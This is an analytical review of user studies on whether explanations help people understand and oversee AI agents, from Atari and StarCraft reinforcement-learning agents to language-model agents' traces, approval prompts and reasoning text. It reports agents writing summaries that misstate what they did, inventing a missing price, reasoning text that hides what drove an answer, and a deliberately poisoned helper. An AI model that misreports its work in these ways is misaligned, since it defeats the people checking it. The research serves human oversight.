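The four agents played the same game but had learned from different rewards. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second for each energy pill and each ghost. The third had learned to survive, and the fourth to lose a life as quickly as possible. The researchers included the fourth because people debugging an agent have to recognise strange goals as well as reasonable ones.

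They took 20 positions and paired each with explanations of all four agents, so participants could not work out the answer from the position alone. Every participant answered four questions with each kind of explanation, then rated how well that kind had helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct goals | People with 3 or 4 right out of 4 | Average rating of understanding (1 to 5) |
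|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

If 100 people guessed, about 68 would get at least one of four questions right, and about five would get three or four right. With saliency maps, the numbers were 67 and five, which is what we would expect if nobody learned anything about the goals from the maps.

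Participants who watched the clips did best with the agent that hunted pills and ghosts, identifying its goal 69.3% of the time. They did worst with the agent that ate dots (40.5%), mistaking it for the pill-and-ghost agent about as often as they identified it correctly. An agent clearing dots will eat pills along the way, so a short clip can fit both goals.

Participants who saw forecasts of reward were best at identifying the agent whose goal was to die, which was the only one whose forecasts showed losses. Even with this clue, they identified it only 50.5% of the time, and they averaged about 30% on the other three.

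When given descriptions of the agent's next action, participants correctly identified the survival goal 46.5% of the time. Much of this apparent success comes from how often they guessed survival for any agent. They gave that answer 144 times in 400, and chose it for about a third of the questions about agents with other goals.

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues conclude that people and networks associate different features with the same goal, so people consistently misread the maps. They may be right, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because if people were guessing, the most popular answer would still be wrong for all four goals about a third of the time.

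The maps and the next-action descriptions were also at a disadvantage, because their designers meant them to explain a single move. Puri and colleagues, who developed SARFA, reported that its maps were more interpretable than earlier ones in human studies with chess positions. Both results can be right, since a map can be more interpretable than older maps and still give people little information about an agent's goal.

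More seriously, no one answered the questions after simply watching the agent play. The clips were the only explanation that showed the agent in action, so an ordinary recording might have worked just as well. Towers and colleagues also included no attention checks in the survey, and several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them. Clearer instructions might raise the scores, but even the best participant got only nine of the 16 questions right.

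### Ratings that did not follow accuracy

Participants rated the next-action descriptions almost as helpful for understanding as the clips, although they named barely half as many goals correctly with the descriptions. They were second most accurate with the reward forecasts but gave them the lowest score in every rating, which may be because the forecasts were the most technical of the four explanations.

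Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With the clips, confidence was related to accuracy, with 31% of "unconfident" answers right, compared with 60% of "very confident" ones. With the next-action descriptions, participants were confident or very confident about 55% of their answers, but only 28% of those were right. Their "very confident" answers had the lowest accuracy, at 21%, though there were only 48 of them.

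A developer who chose an explanation by its ratings would therefore find little difference between the clips and the next-action descriptions. Many developers have not collected ratings. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

### Early tests of saliency maps

An early study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), had a more encouraging result. Thirty-one students watched a normal agent play Breakout, as well as one that had learned to rely on "hint pixels" the researchers had added to the picture. After watching ordinary videos, 67.7% said the second agent was using the ball. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% said it was using the hint pixels.

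As in the wolf-on-snow example, the cue was in a separate part of the picture. The students only had to say which part of the picture the agent was using, which is what a saliency map shows. They had all watched the videos without saliency maps first, so a second viewing may also have helped a little. These results don't conflict with those for Ms. Pac-Man, because people there had to infer a goal from the highlighted areas.

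*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes a test in which people matched saliency maps to clips of Pac-Man, explained Pac-Man's behaviour and predicted its next move. Participants could match the maps to the right scenes, but they could do that by recognising the layout, without knowing why Pac-Man was moving.

### Describing an agent and predicting it

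Anderson and colleagues measured two kinds of understanding in 124 students who had never taken an AI course, most of whom had played real-time strategy games. The students followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. Before each decision, they predicted which of four targets the agent would attack. Then they saw its choice, with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored each description against a list of the agent's main principles.

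Students who saw both the reward bars and the maps wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw no explanations. Students who saw only one of the two did not do significantly better than those who saw neither. Overall, students who saw the reward bars, with or without the maps, wrote significantly better descriptions than all those who did not see the bars. The same comparison for the maps fell just short of statistical significance.

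Each type of explanation also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 students who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. All eight who noticed its exaggerated aversion to harming its own side had also seen reward bars. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, since ten of the 15 who mentioned this had seen the maps.

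Some of the improvement may be in vocabulary. The researchers introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, so anyone who remembered that had part of a good description. The students' observation about the agent's fear is more convincing, because no one had told them about it.

Their predictions improved much less clearly. No group got better over the 14 decisions, and the best explanation changed from one decision to the next. On three decisions, students with both explanations were the least accurate and students with neither were the most accurate. One student with no explanations correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another, who had both, tried to weigh the agent's health, the target's health and whether the target was a friend, and predicted wrongly.

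People given both the maps and the bars also took longer than the time added by each alone would suggest. They ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. For four of the decisions, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest, every group could do worse than guessing.

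Anderson and colleagues argue that averaging over such different situations hides the effects of the explanations. Their argument is reasonable, but it also means the study gives no general evidence that explanations improved prediction. A student could write a better description of the agent and still be unable to predict its next action.

### A causal explanation that improved prediction

Explanations did improve people's predictions of an agent's actions in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. The researchers showed 120 people clips of an agent playing StarCraft II and let three of the four groups ask why it had or hadn't taken an action. One group received answers based on a causal diagram of the game, and another received the same kind of answers with more detailed actions. The third group learned only which quantities an action was likely to increase. The fourth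 saw the clips without explanations.

Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. They scored two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for a mistake.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant quantities | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing that helped them. Rescoring "I don't know" as zero barely changed the averages. With that scoring, people with causal explanations were right 68% of the time, and people with clips alone 53%. The causal group did significantly better than both of the last two groups in the table, but the group with the detailed version did not.

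People rated the causal explanations as more complete and satisfying than the list of relevant quantities. The group given causal explanations made better predictions, but they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher than either comparison group did. Their trust in the agent did not differ significantly either. The researchers suggest that trust may take more interaction to develop, or that this agent was not a trustworthy player.

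People may have learned about the game rather than the agent. If an explanation teaches someone that supply depots lead to a larger army, they can predict the moves of any competent player who wants a larger army. Participants with more StarCraft experience did not score higher, so general knowledge of the game was not enough. Still, the test can't separate what people learned about this agent from what they learned about the game. The difference may not matter much to an operator whose agent is competent, but it would matter if the agent had a fault that the diagram left out.

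### Summaries, reward bars and driving

Some designers have added local explanations to policy summaries. In 2021, Huber and colleagues combined summaries with saliency maps, then measured participants' mental models, ability to pick the better agent, and satisfaction. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which Huber co-wrote, reports that the summaries helped but the maps added little. One possible reason is that people found the maps hard to make out in a moving video.

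The later study therefore used still pictures with reward bars. It had 127 participants for a simulated motorway and 159 for Pac-Man. The motorway agents had different priorities. "Fast and Furious", for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. Participants saw moments chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that picks high-stakes states. Half saw them as short videos and half as stills with reward bars. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent put first or whether it was indifferent.

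Reward bars significantly improved the answers in both settings. Choosing which moments to show helped only in Pac-Man, and only without bars. Combining the two may be useful when an agent's preferences are close. When the "Fast and Furious" agent only slightly preferred speed to changing lanes, participants with bars answered correctly 55% of the time with chosen moments and 44% with random ones. Without bars, they scored 26% with chosen moments and 18% with random ones, both below the 33% expected from guessing. An agent that favors speed has to keep changing lanes to overtake, so the videos may have misled people about which it preferred.

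However, participants had to say which reward mattered more, and the bars displayed a value for each reward. The researchers admit that the bars may have suited the task too well. Asking participants to predict what "Fast and Furious" will do behind a slow lorry would better test whether they understand the drivers.

Again, people's ratings did not reflect which explanations had helped. On the motorway, confidence and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In Pac-Man, people who saw random videos gave slightly lower ratings than everyone else, but people who saw chosen videos were as satisfied as people who saw bars, even though those with bars gave much better answers. Towers and colleagues list this study among those in which people performed poorly while feeling confident, but that description omits how much the bars improved the answers.

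*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports the same gap in a small study of teams of agents. Twenty people were shown how several agents divided up their tasks, both in the researchers' summary and in separate flowcharts for each agent. They answered questions about coordination better with the summary, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it. The researchers think the flowcharts may have appealed to people because they looked familiar.

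A car can also explain its driving in words, such as "slowing down because the light ahead is red." The passenger can see whether the light is red, but not whether it made the car brake. If the software learned to write these explanations from human commentary, they could be as unfaithful as the written justifications for bird labels.

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, working for DARPA, studied what happens when people can advise a system as well as hear its explanations. Turek's finding that advice increased trust more than explanations alone comes from this work. The finding does not show that people understood the system's decisions better. A passenger who can tell a car to slow down has less to fear from its mistakes, whether or not she can predict them.

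### Working with an agent that fails

Some of the strongest signs of understanding come from StarCraft II sessions that Druce and colleagues ran at Charles River Analytics, a company in DARPA's program. Players defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group over to an AI helper. The researchers had "poisoned" the helper with hidden rules that made it fail in about a third of the attacks. Under one rule, it stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

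Players first defended the base alone, then with the helper, and finally with the helper after studying explanations of its behaviour. Druce and colleagues report that the explanations improved players' mental models and scores, neither of which had improved significantly before. Players became better at deciding when to use the helper. Many also learned to use their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the helper would not fail.

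A player who does this must have learned something about the cause of the failure, because changing the situation to get the result she wants is harder to do by luck than picking one of four answers. But these failures followed rules simple enough to state in one sentence, and failures in an ordinary network may follow no such rule. The explanations also came last for everyone, so practice may have contributed to the result. Druce and colleagues leave the number of participants and the full statistics to another paper.

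The players needed a lot of help to get this far. Some had decided after a few failures that the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it. An experimenter taught them the interface and led them through the explanations. The players read each one aloud and said what they thought it meant before they could explore on their own. Strongly contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour helped correct their ideas. An operator given the same interface without this training might keep their first impression of the agent.

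Sometimes an agent has no general strategy for anyone to understand. Before the StarCraft sessions, the team tried to explain an agent that played Amidar well and seemed to dodge its enemies cleverly. Their software could not produce sensible explanations of the agent's moves. When they moved the player, marked parts of the maze as already visited or removed the enemies, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the room because that is in the script and would not know what to do in a different scene.

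An observer who describes this agent as cautious will predict its behavior well until something in the maze changes. The observer would score high on a test that used only familiar positions, so the test has to include unfamiliar ones. The researchers concluded that a simpler and more consistent agent may do better in a team with people than a more capable one.

### Small surveys

A short survey can establish little about whether people understand an explanation. In 2026, Merhout and Inclezan asked 12 people about two explanations from their nurse-scheduling program, which follows written rules. Nine of the 12 said that each explanation made sense at first reading, and most said they understood it well. Merhout and Inclezan didn't ask anyone to predict a schedule, or compare the explanations with different ones or with no explanation. With only 12 people, one answer also changes a percentage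 by more than eight points.

The survey also failed to detect a problem with one of the explanations. A user had asked why a nurse called Howard was not on the day shift. The program searched for alternative schedules, stopped at a time limit and used the last one it had found. The explanation it generated was that with Howard on that shift, "all possible schedules would violate policies", although the program had not finished checking them. Every participant said that this explanation made sense, three of them after rereading it. Five wanted more information, but the survey had no question that could reveal that the claim was unverified.

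Zhang and colleagues asked eight experts in strategy games to rate CausalXRL, their system of automatically learned causal diagrams. Most of the average ratings for explanation quality were above 4 out of 5, as were all the ratings for trust. One expert was confused by a loop between two kinds of unit until the experimenter explained it, so his rating may partly reflect that explanation.

This study did include a prediction test, in which the experts answered all eight questions correctly with the diagrams and four out of eight without them. If each expert answered one question with the diagrams and one without, the difference comes from four people. By chance alone, all four would do better in the same condition one time in eight. The diagrams were also not the only difference between the conditions, because only the comparison condition let experts look back at earlier moments in the game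 and see how much each feature contributed. Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory. Surveys this small can show a designer which sentence or arrow confuses people, as both of these did.

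## Can people follow what a language-model agent did and why?

A language-model agent does a task by writing text and using tools, such as a web browser, a spreadsheet or a program that runs code. After each action it receives the result and writes its next step in words. This should make it much easier to follow than an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man and outputs only moves. In the studies so far, better displays have mostly made people faster and more confident, but there is little sign that people catch more of the agent's mistakes.

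### What agents show

A trace is the displayed record of an agent's work. In current systems, it can include an overview of the planned steps, a description of each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, links to sources, and screenshots (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*).

Magentic-UI, the research system they studied, has most of these features. The user types a task and can edit the agent's plan before the agent starts. While the agent works, one panel lists its actions under the relevant step of the plan, and another shows the browser live. Collapsing a step replaces its actions with a short summary. The software also takes regular screenshots, and at the end it displays an answer with a summary of the process.

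Ordinary software can record the clicks and screenshots in a trace, but the language model writes the reasons and summaries, so those are claims rather than records. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) gives the example of a summary that describes how an agent found a product meeting every condition, when the agent never applied the right filters and missed a product that qualified. A link to the source may not expose the mistake, because the page can open without the filters and sort order that the agent used.

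A full log would show what an agent did, but full logs are long. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 web-agent logs and marked the steps a person would need to see to check the answer. The average log had about 12 steps, and only three were needed. The rest included page loads, scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

### Looking for errors in a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin's team ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

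In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once and could change its plan or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together failed to order a pizza correctly in one of nine attempts. They got a list of tuna appetisers wrong in five of ten attempts, and in ten of twelve they miscalculated how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

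Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. Someone who checks this way will usually miss an invented price for a child's ticket. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

The second study tested three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand for tasks the agent had already finished:

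- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a written answer in which key phrases linked to screenshots
- a specification, which listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed, for example that a family would bring no guests to a museum.

Participants recognised 9 of 23 faulty answers with the flowchart, 12 with the linked text and 15 with the specification. They took nearly nine minutes per task with the specification, compared with six and a half with each of the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

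People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show that the agent took sensible steps, opening the museum's website, finding the prices and adding them up, without showing that it read the wrong price. Similarly, people shown attention maps expected a model to answer correctly because it had looked in the right part of the picture. But participants also struggled without the context of the process, and they returned to the full trace most often when they had the specification.

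In the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

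| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time per task | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare effects on seconds with effects on ratings:

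g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new interface and the ordinary trace, and s is the standard deviation within the two groups. J is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. When people caught an error, they were on average 41 seconds faster with the new interface. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds and J was 0.97, which gives g = −0.65. By the paper's cut-offs, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The first two rows use a version of g for paired measurements.

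With so few people, these effects are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time taken to catch an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the new interface may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence in missed errors, from 0.01 to 1.88, only just excludes zero.

The averages in the paper also imply that the new interface didn't help participants catch more errors. They missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 11 of 24 with the new interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right if they were using the new interface.

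Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks in the interface may have raised participants' confidence. The interface ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace indicated that the agent had met it, even if it hadn't. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Many did the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two conditions. They would be less likely to do that in everyday use, where people use an agent to avoid the work.

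### Live pages, timelines and step-by-step spreadsheets

HANSEL, built by Zhang and colleagues, tries to make checking easier by showing users the web pages themselves. A language model picks out the pages the answer depends on. The software then reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place and highlights the relevant parts in red. A user who asked for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit can see that the agent searched in Highland Park instead, correct the location on the page and read the new result.

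Fourteen people used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary interface with source links for another four. Both interfaces included the agent's full list of steps. People who reached the right answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. They were right 82.1% of the time with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, which was not a significant difference. When the agent was wrong, they found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it. The difference in their confidence was much clearer, at 6.05 out of 7 with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

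This is much the same pattern as in Grunde-McLaughlin's third study, with different software and different people. Some participants used HANSEL's pages as a starting point for their own check. Others mainly checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected and then accepted its answer. In a separate test, HANSEL missed about one in seven of the pages the researchers had marked as evidence, and a user is unlikely to notice a missing page.

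People answered questions about an agent's work faster and more accurately with a new display in Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), *AgentGUI*. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two long agent runs, viewing one run in the agent's existing dashboard and the other in AgentGUI, which visually separates reasoning, tool requests and results and adds a timeline. They took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. A single score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

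The questions covered topics such as how the agent had spent its time, which files it had produced and which commands it had run. Participants also received guidance on where to find the relevant information. The test therefore shows that people can look up what an agent did more easily when the trace has a clear layout, but not whether they could judge the quality of the agent's work, as participants had to do in the other two studies.

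The best evidence that an interface improved people's understanding of an agent's work comes from work on spreadsheets. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an agent that pauses after each important change and shows the formula it used, the cells involved and a reason for the step. The user can ask a question, correct only that step or try an alternative without losing the original.

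Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. After each task, they explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the points in each explanation, such as a step, a formula, a specific cell, a reason for a change or a mistake by the agent. Explanations averaged 4.38 points with PISTA and 2.94 with the other version, a statistically significant difference.

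However, the researchers counted what people mentioned, not how much they got right. PISTA had also just shown participants the formulas and reasons that earned points. The fuller explanations did not come with better spreadsheets. Participants completed about half of the subtasks with either version (53% and 50%).

Sabouri and colleagues argue that people oversee an agent better by taking part in its work than by reviewing it afterwards. When using PISTA, their participants found slightly more problems (2.12 per session, compared with 1.75) and wrote shorter instructions. But one participant who trusted PISTA more said they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking it. Taking part in each step gives people more chances to catch a mistake, but it may also make them feel they have already checked the work.

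### Approving a single action

Many agents ask the user for approval before taking an action that affects the outside world. The request usually describes only the next action, but whether that action is acceptable may depend on earlier ones. Suppose a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. If the agent then asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, the user cannot tell from the request that the agent built the file from the individual invoices.

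*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four approval screens. The first had a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original limits and a full log of earlier events. The fourth had the same facts as the third but organised them by consequence. For example, it showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It highlighted the events that supported this statement and left the user to decide whether the action was acceptable.

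Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen, made 12 decisions each, or 960 in total. Half of the requests broke the user's stated limits.

| Approval screen | Comprehension | Approved requests that broke the limits | Approved acceptable requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.1% | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with exact details | 67.9% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 76.7% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
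| Same facts, organised by consequence | 81.7% | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is unclear which information helped most, because the log and the user's limits appeared together. A short reminder of the limits might have achieved much of the gain and taken less time.

Organising the facts by consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment for factors such as task type, comprehension was 5.1 points higher than with the log (95% interval −4.1 to +14.8). Approvals of requests that broke the limits were 7.9 points lower (interval −19.7 to +3.8). When a breach depended on a connection across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each screen, which is disappointing because a statement that connects the steps should help most in those cases.

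Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. They do not list the comprehension questions when describing their measures, so the percentages are hard to interpret. People who see a bad request half the time are also likely more alert than people who see one a month.

The design does have one clear advantage over a summary written by the agent, because its statements come from software that records the agent's actual tool calls rather than from the agent's description of them. But the researchers assumed in their user study that these statements were correct. They say that a future study should show people wrong or incomplete statements and measure whether they notice. The experience with green ticks suggests that many people would not notice the errors.

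### Asking questions about a plan

A user who doesn't understand a trace might prefer to ask about it. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) tested whether free conversation works better than a fixed menu of questions. A conventional planning algorithm, not a language model, produced the plans, so the study is better evidence about conversation as a format than about language-model agents.

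Participants planned a family's afternoon with more activities than the time allowed. To explain why an activity didn't fit, the software looked for a minimal conflict, which is a set of goals that can't all be achieved together, though dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. Cooking dinner and taking the children to a match form such a conflict if both have to happen in the evening.

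One group of 65 people picked questions from a menu and received answers based on templates. Another group of 66 could type questions in their own words or click on suggestions. A language model turned each question into a formal query, the software computed the answer, and a language model put the answer into words. The main task had 19 goals and 224 conflicts. Each goal was worth points, and participants had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination they could.

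People who used conversation averaged 20.8 out of 27 points and people who used the menu averaged 20.5, a difference that was not significant. The conversation group asked about 11 questions, compared with 23 for the menu group, but the software could turn one broad question into many queries. The conversation group also rated the explanations as more helpful.

Within the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.33. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that conversational explanations build on one another, but it could equally mean that keener participants both asked more and planned better. Every participant received explanations, so the study can't show how much either version helped compared with having none. An earlier study cited in the paper found that explanations of conflicts worked better than no explanations.

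Lay users in a pilot study often struggled to think of questions. In the main study, the software suggested 62% of the questions that the conversation group asked, so a chat box alone is probably not enough. The researchers found that the language model interpreted 91 of 100 questions correctly, but they did not measure whether it put the computed answers into words accurately. It did have correct answers to start from, whereas a language model that explains its own plan has no separate calculation to draw on.

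### Reading the reasoning text

Users may read a model's reasoning text to find out why it did something, but *State over Tokens* (2025) warned that the text can leave out what drove the answer. For example, if a user's question hints at the answer she expects, the model could follow the hint but write a derivation that never mentions it. The derivation then wouldn't show her that the hint drove the answer. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have found unfaithful explanations even in highly capable models.

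A reader can also misjudge what a step did even when the step is in the text. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured this problem separately. They used reasoning texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for 15 simple school maths problems. To test whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else the same and had the model write the later sentence again. If its meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the deleted sentence. They turned off randomness in the models' output so that only the deletion could cause a change.

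Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question marked a target sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to pick the earlier sentence whose removal would change the target. They also saw how the changed sentence would begin. They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither familiarity with AI nor time spent on a question was related to accuracy. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

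One problem, in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, shows why the test was so hard. The highlighted sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although a natural choice is the one that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find".

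The deletion test can miss a sentence's importance when the same information appears elsewhere, just as covering one wheel of a truck can fail to show that a classifier relies on wheels. The original problem also gives the length of the sprint, so the model can still use it after the sentence that repeats it is deleted. Deleting the filler remark changed what the model wrote next, but there is no sign that it changed the model's calculation of how far James runs. A participant who chose the sentence restating the problem was wrong about the effect of deletion but had a sensible idea of where the information was.

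The results are therefore strong evidence that people can't tell which sentence affects the wording of a later one, and weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem. Participants were right 37.8% of the time for DeepSeek-R1's texts but only 20.9% for Qwen's. Levy and colleagues argue that people should treat reasoning text as an artefact to investigate and not take it at face value. That advice seems sound even if their test exaggerates the problem, because a reader who can't predict a sentence's effect has no good way to tell a necessary step from an unnecessary one.

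Shorter text is easier to read, but a high clarity rating doesn't show that a text explains the model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed four groups of 25 people the same five questions and answers with different kinds of reasoning. The first group saw DeepSeek-R1's raw text. The second saw a summary of that text and the third saw an explanation based on it, both written by another language model. The fourth saw a short justification that an algorithm assembled from the relevant facts in the source passage.

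People rated how well they understood the reasoning on a five-point scale, averaging 3.46 for the raw text, 4.55 for the summaries, 4.27 for the explanations and 4.56 for the assembled justifications. They found the raw text much more mentally demanding than the summaries (4.65 versus 2.87). Nobody had to predict an answer or find a mistake, so these ratings measure only how well people felt they understood.

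The assembled justifications also received the highest rating, 4.86, for helping people understand why the model had reached its conclusion. Yet an algorithm had built them from the passage, so they didn't record any model's reasoning. Summaries can still be useful, but developers can't judge from readers' approval whether a summary has kept the steps that mattered. Bhambri and colleagues also trained four smaller models on each kind of text, and three of them learned most from the raw text that people liked least. The researchers conclude that developers should write explanations for users separately and leave the raw text for the models.

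Another option is to keep the reasoning but change its layout. *ReTrace* (2025) sorts a model's reasoning into labelled stages and shows them in two kinds of interactive diagram. People understood the reasoning more accurately and with less effort from either diagram than from plain text. Like AgentGUI, these diagrams make it easier to see what the text contains, but they can't show a cause that the model left out.

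Readers may also stop looking for faults once they agree with the conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers deliberately introduced flaws into models' reasoning about moral scenes and tested how 800 people responded to it. People tended to keep trusting the model if they agreed with its judgement, even when its reasoning was faulty. They were also less likely to notice errors when the text had a confident tone.

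## Why do people feel they understand when they do not?

People felt they understood agents playing Ms. Pac-Man even when they could not name the agents' goals. Better displays of a language-model agent's work made people more confident but did not help them catch more mistakes. These displays and tasks had little in common, so part of the cause is probably how people judge their own understanding. Most experiments on this with AI explanations date from 2019 to 2023 and used simple or simulated models, but how people judge their understanding is unlikely to have changed much since.

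### Knowing how to use something

Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood everyday objects such as zips and can openers. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale and rated their understanding of 48 items. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

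People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain what they knew. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence does not fully explain it.

One suggested cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves. Similarly, an analyst asked on a questionnaire whether she understands a classifier may say yes because she can open a heatmap and find the bright regions.

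Receiving an explanation may make this worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* reports that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding while receiving an explanation. That observation concerns teaching, but *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik et al., 2021) looked for the illusion in users of AI explanations, through moderated sessions with 40 people and an online study with 107 crowd workers, none of them technical users. Participants saw SHAP values for single predictions and had to infer the model's general behavior, and their sense of understanding fell when the researchers tested it.

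Asking users to explain a system is therefore an easy way to reduce false confidence. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. An analyst who struggles to explain how a zip fastener works might also become less confident that she understands her software, without learning anything about which clips it mislabels.

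### Assuming the classifier sees the same things

Belief projection is the assumption that a system judges things as the user would. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), participants expected a classifier's labels to match their own when they were given no explanations. Examples chosen by Bayesian teaching, which simulates a learner, weakened this assumption and improved their predictions of the classifier's labels. Saliency maps helped them detect errors in familiar categories, while whole pictures helped them predict correct labels in unfamiliar ones.

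Projection is hard to notice because a user who assumes that an accurate classifier judges pictures as she does will usually predict its answers correctly. Each correct prediction seems to confirm that she knows how the classifier decides. She can discover her mistake only from pictures that she and the classifier label differently, and a small random sample may contain none.

### Reasons with nothing in them

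People may also be reassured by the mere presence of a reason. For example, the analyst's software might display a message that it labelled a clip "loading" because its analysis indicated loading. The message has the form of an explanation but adds nothing to the label.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested explanations of this kind, which they call placebic, in *The impact of placebic explanations on trust in intelligent systems*. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group received real explanations, another placebic ones and a third none. People trusted the system about as much with placebic explanations as with real ones.

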